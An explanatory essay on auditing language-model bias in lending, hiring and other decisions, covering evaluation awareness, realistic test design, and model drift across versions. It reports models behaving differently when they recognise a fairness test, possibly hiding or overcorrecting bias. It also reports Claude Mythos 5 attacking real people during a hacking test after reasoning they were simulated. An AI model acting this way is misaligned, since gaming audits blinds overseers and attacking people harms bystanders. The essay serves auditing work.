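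Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use, contrary to the obvious guess that models behave better when they recognise a test. The study covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, with correct and wrong descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

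A small experiment on a newer model seems to point the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, since the added line also hints at what the test measures. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

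### What recognition does to a matched pair

Matched pairs give some protection. If the loan screener takes every application for a test and becomes stricter with all of them, both versions of each pair suffer about equally and the gap between them may survive. The greater danger is that the screener recognises a test of fairness in particular. If it does so for a share r of the pairs, then

measured gap = r × gap when it suspects a fairness test + (1 − r) × gap in ordinary use

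Suppose the screener favours the majority religion by 4 points in ordinary use but shows no preference when it classifies an input as a likely fairness test. If it classifies 75% of the pairs this way, the audit will measure a gap of 1 point, which even an audit with 1,600 pairs would probably not detect. If it instead overcorrects on those pairs and favours the minority by 2 points, the measured gap will be 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5 points, which is in the wrong direction.

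Overcorrection of this kind is plausible, because GPT-4.1 switched from favouring men to favouring women in a scholarship scenario when Christian and Mazor told it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. Overcorrection might explain some of the preferences for minority applicants that Arcuschin and colleagues found. If the models were reacting to signs of a fairness test, they may not show the same preferences when assessing real applicants.

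The published figures on test awareness come from alignment audits and agent tasks, so they may not apply to a short prompt about a loan. Many bias audits are easy to recognize as tests because they state race or religion in a sentence that few real applications would contain, about an invented person with a borderline case. But a short prompt in a fixed format doesn't by itself indicate a test, since a screener in use receives thousands of them. A lender can therefore take real applications, change one detail in each, and send them through its usual software, so that the changed detail is the only clue. An outside auditor who has never seen the lender's prompt cannot do this.

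The lender can also test directly whether recognizing an audit changes the screener's answers, by running the same pairs with and without a line saying that the prompt comes from a fairness audit. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the line should mention fairness, since saying only that the prompt is a test may have no effect. If adding the line shrinks the gap from 4 points to 0, the original audit is trustworthy only if the screener rarely recognized it as an audit without being told. If the gap stays at 4, recognition is unlikely to be hiding much bias.

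A bad result is harder to interpret when the target suspected that nothing was real. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its victims were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

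This seems true of bias audits too. A screener that discriminates when it classifies applicants as fictional could classify real ones the same way. But Hsu and Arnesen's finding is a reason not to assume the bias will be equally large in real use.

### Making tests look real

Several groups have tried to make tests harder to recognise. According to Slater and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues (2026) made scenarios more realistic by giving auditor models a library of real codebases, and Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach as one of several measures.

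When Slater and colleagues tried a single codebase, it noticeably improved realism only where scenarios had scored lower without it. In the reward-hacking scenarios that Grok 4.5 wrote, the average realism rating rose from 6.8 to 8.3 out of 10 with one target and from 6.3 to 7.5 with the other. In the eight other combinations, the scenarios already scored between 7.4 and 8.7, and the codebase changed the ratings by at most 0.6. The three judges agreed very little about realism, partly because most of their ratings fell in a narrow range. The target may also find a scenario unrealistic even when a judge finds it convincing.

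OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking recent conversations with users, removing identifying details, and using them to simulate how a new model would behave after release. This makes the test inputs representative of recent use. Outsiders could try the same with public collections of conversations, but OpenAI warns that people now use AI so differently that older collections may not reveal the same failures.

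For a lender, the equivalent is last year's applications with one detail changed. The drawback is that the test uses real people's financial records, and removing names and addresses to protect those people makes the applications somewhat less realistic.

Even a very realistic test cannot fully settle whether its results hold in use. To check that the test is realistic enough, auditors have to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in use, but the test was meant to ensure that they would not have to wait for that evidence.

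### From one kind of decision to another

Evidence is mixed on whether an audit result from one task holds in another, for example, whether a screener with no religious bias in loan decisions will also have none when it handles complaints. The gender and race biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found mostly favored the same groups in all three of their tasks, but more specific biases, such as one in favor of good English, did not carry over consistently.

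Audit results in medicine may differ from those in both hiring and lending. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports an audit of 24 model configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians. The models' severity ratings differed by no more than one point between patients of different races or sexes, and the few small differences within single models favoured Black patients. The comparison with hiring and lending is loose because the studies used different models and prompts, but a lender's audit would clearly be a poor substitute for a hospital's. The paper recommends auditing each configuration in use separately.

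What a model says about groups is an even weaker guide to its decisions. Li and colleagues compared the two in six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. To measure stated attitudes, they described someone who had decided, for example, to evacuate before a flood, and asked which gender the person was most likely to have. "Unknown" was one of the options. To measure decisions, they had each model play 100 characters from each group and choose whether to evacuate. In both cases the measure was

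disparity = highest rate among the groups − lowest rate among the groups

Chance alone produces a large gap between the highest and lowest group rates. With six racial groups of 100 characters each and a true rate of 50% in every group, the gap would average about 13 points. The researchers therefore counted a gap as a disparity only if it was larger than 95% of the gaps chance would produce.

The more advanced models showed little bias when asked directly, but their characters' decisions differed significantly in nearly every combination of group and scenario, and the disparities were larger than in earlier models. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model can get a perfect score on the direct questions by always answering "unknown", and the characters differed in more than their group. Still, these models would have passed an audit that used only the direct questions.

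Järviniemi and colleagues found a starker version of the same mismatch. Claude Mythos 5 often carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Even within one kind of decision, a bias can vary with the details of the case. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models play a venture capital fund that decides whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Founders from elite universities generally got more money, whether the start-up sold language lessons, financial software or healthcare. This premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of six models and six businesses, and statistically clear in 33. But in five of the models, it was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for some businesses as for others. In the sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol, it disappeared for climate technology. An auditor who had tested only one business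 could have reported the direction of the bias with some confidence, but not its size.

### The same audit a year later

Facchini's main question was how long such an audit result holds. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The result counts as evidence for up to a year, which makes sense only if the tool changes little in that time.

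The test varied the founder's name, which signalled gender and one of six origins, and the founder's university. Combining 36 names, two levels of prestige and three countries gave 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, making 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six models on all six businesses five weeks later. Over 13 months, the runs made 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

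The elite premium is a good test case because it is large and appears in every model. Facchini does not claim that it is unfair.

Only one of the four original models was still available under its old name and from the same host in September 2026. This was a dated version of GPT-4.1, which is supposed to stay fixed. The prompts were identical to the last character, yet the pattern of preferences had changed:

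| Preference of GPT-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French over white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Female over male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chinese over American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Each figure is a gap in the amount invested, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In euros, the elite premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000.

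A joint test of all nine preferences gave p = 0.005, so the overall pattern probably changed. It is much less certain which preferences changed. None of the nine changes was significant on its own under the stricter test, which allows for differences between individual names and corrects for the number of comparisons. Only one repeat run was done to show how much the model varies anyway. In that repeat, the elite and French preferences moved far less in five weeks than they had in a year, but the preference for women moved just as much.

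The cause is unknown too. OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a fixed model's output, but there is no record of such a change in this period. The 2025 responses did not include the name of the model that produced them, so an unannounced change of model is also possible. Facchini developed the theory behind these comparisons after collecting the data from both Septembers, so the comparisons are closer to exploration than to a test of a prediction.

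### Successors with the same bias in another form

The other three originals had gone. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. All four developers offered a successor, and every successor also favoured elite founders:

| Original and successor | Elite premium (€) | Elite premium (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
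| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

The overall pattern of preferences differed in all four pairs of models. For the elite premium, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. Three of the pairs compare a 2025 run with a 2026 run, so their differences may reflect other changes over that year as well as the change of model. Only the two OpenAI models were run on the same day.

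DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave the elite ones about €30,000 more. The new model funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who kept measuring only the amount per funded founder would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds, when most of it had moved to the decision about whom to fund.

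Newer models also recognise tests more often (evaluation awareness), so a successor that looks less biased than its predecessor may only be better at recognising the audit.

### Notice of changes

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five developers and of DeepSeek's host. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The promised notice before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and given three.

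The model behind a name can change. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A lender that had audited the older model and did not read the changelog would have kept using the same name without knowing that the audit no longer applied.

### Remedies and what each would miss

Facchini proposes auditing whole classes of models, keeping a record of the version behind every response, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

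**Auditing a class.** If a bias appears in every model tested from every developer, a lender can expect to find it in the next model too. Such an audit takes many calls; the October round, with six models and six businesses, took 194,400, 36 times as many as a single run. It also gives only a rough idea of how large the bias is in any one model, since the elite premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in the 2026 runs on the original business. And it cannot be used to predict peculiarities of a single model, such as GPT-4.1's brief preference for French names.

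**Version records.** Storing the version label returned with each response takes almost no effort and would let a lender show later which model an audit described. But the label can stay the same while the behaviour changes. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged label. Facchini cannot say whether the model changed or its results merely varied, and a record of labels would not have revealed any change. A more detailed fingerprint of the server's configuration might, but the developer would have to provide it.

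**Auditing after each change** directs effort where it is most likely to matter, but it works only for announced changes. Infrastructure changes usually have no public date. Even an announced change can leave a gap, as when Google's changelog entry described a redirection already in force. Until the new audit was finished, the lender would have had to use an unaudited screener or go without one.

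A lender could run small tests at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes, but small tests miss small changes. Two runs of 5,400 calls can reliably detect a change of 0.10 in the elite premium, about the size of GPT-4.1's shift. Cutting each run to 540 calls raises the smallest reliably detectable change by a factor of √10, to about 0.32. Weekly tests at the usual 5% significance threshold would also raise two or three false alarms a year.

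A lender can most reliably prevent unannounced changes by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines. The lender then decides when the model changes, but has to maintain it and may have to use a weaker one.

### When it is still the same system

All these remedies depend on knowing whether the screener in use is the one the auditor tested. A developer can put new weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) behind an old name, as Google did, or give a new name to an unchanged model. A rule based on names would wrongly keep the audit in the first case and discard it in the second. In Facchini's runs, the elite premium was 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 for the model that replaced it.

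Going by weights works in both of those cases but fails in others. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which could change how it answers some loan applications. The lender might also rewrite its prompt, which the developer's records would not show.

A lender can compare two models' behaviour only on the inputs it tests. If a new model with new weights gives the same answers as the old one on all 5,400 test prompts, the audit results for the attributes in those prompts carry over, but the new model could have a new bias about something else. The case for carrying results over is stronger when a model has only been renamed, because with the same weights, settings and surrounding software, it should behave as before even on untested inputs.

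Whether behaviour has stayed the same also depends on the measure. From GPT-4.1 to its successor, the elite premium nearly doubled in euros but hardly changed in standard deviations. From one Mistral model to the next, it fell slightly in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations because the newer model's amounts varied much less. The euro figure is more useful to a founder who wants to know how much money a degree is worth, and standard deviations are more useful for comparing the degree's influence with that of everything else.

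Any behavioural standard also needs a tolerance for ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of one run, and the average for that run was twice the figure measured five weeks later. With a tolerance of 0.10, the model would have counted as a different system in the second half of the run. A lender could repeat the run several times during the first audit to measure how much the model varies without any known change, and then set the tolerance above that.
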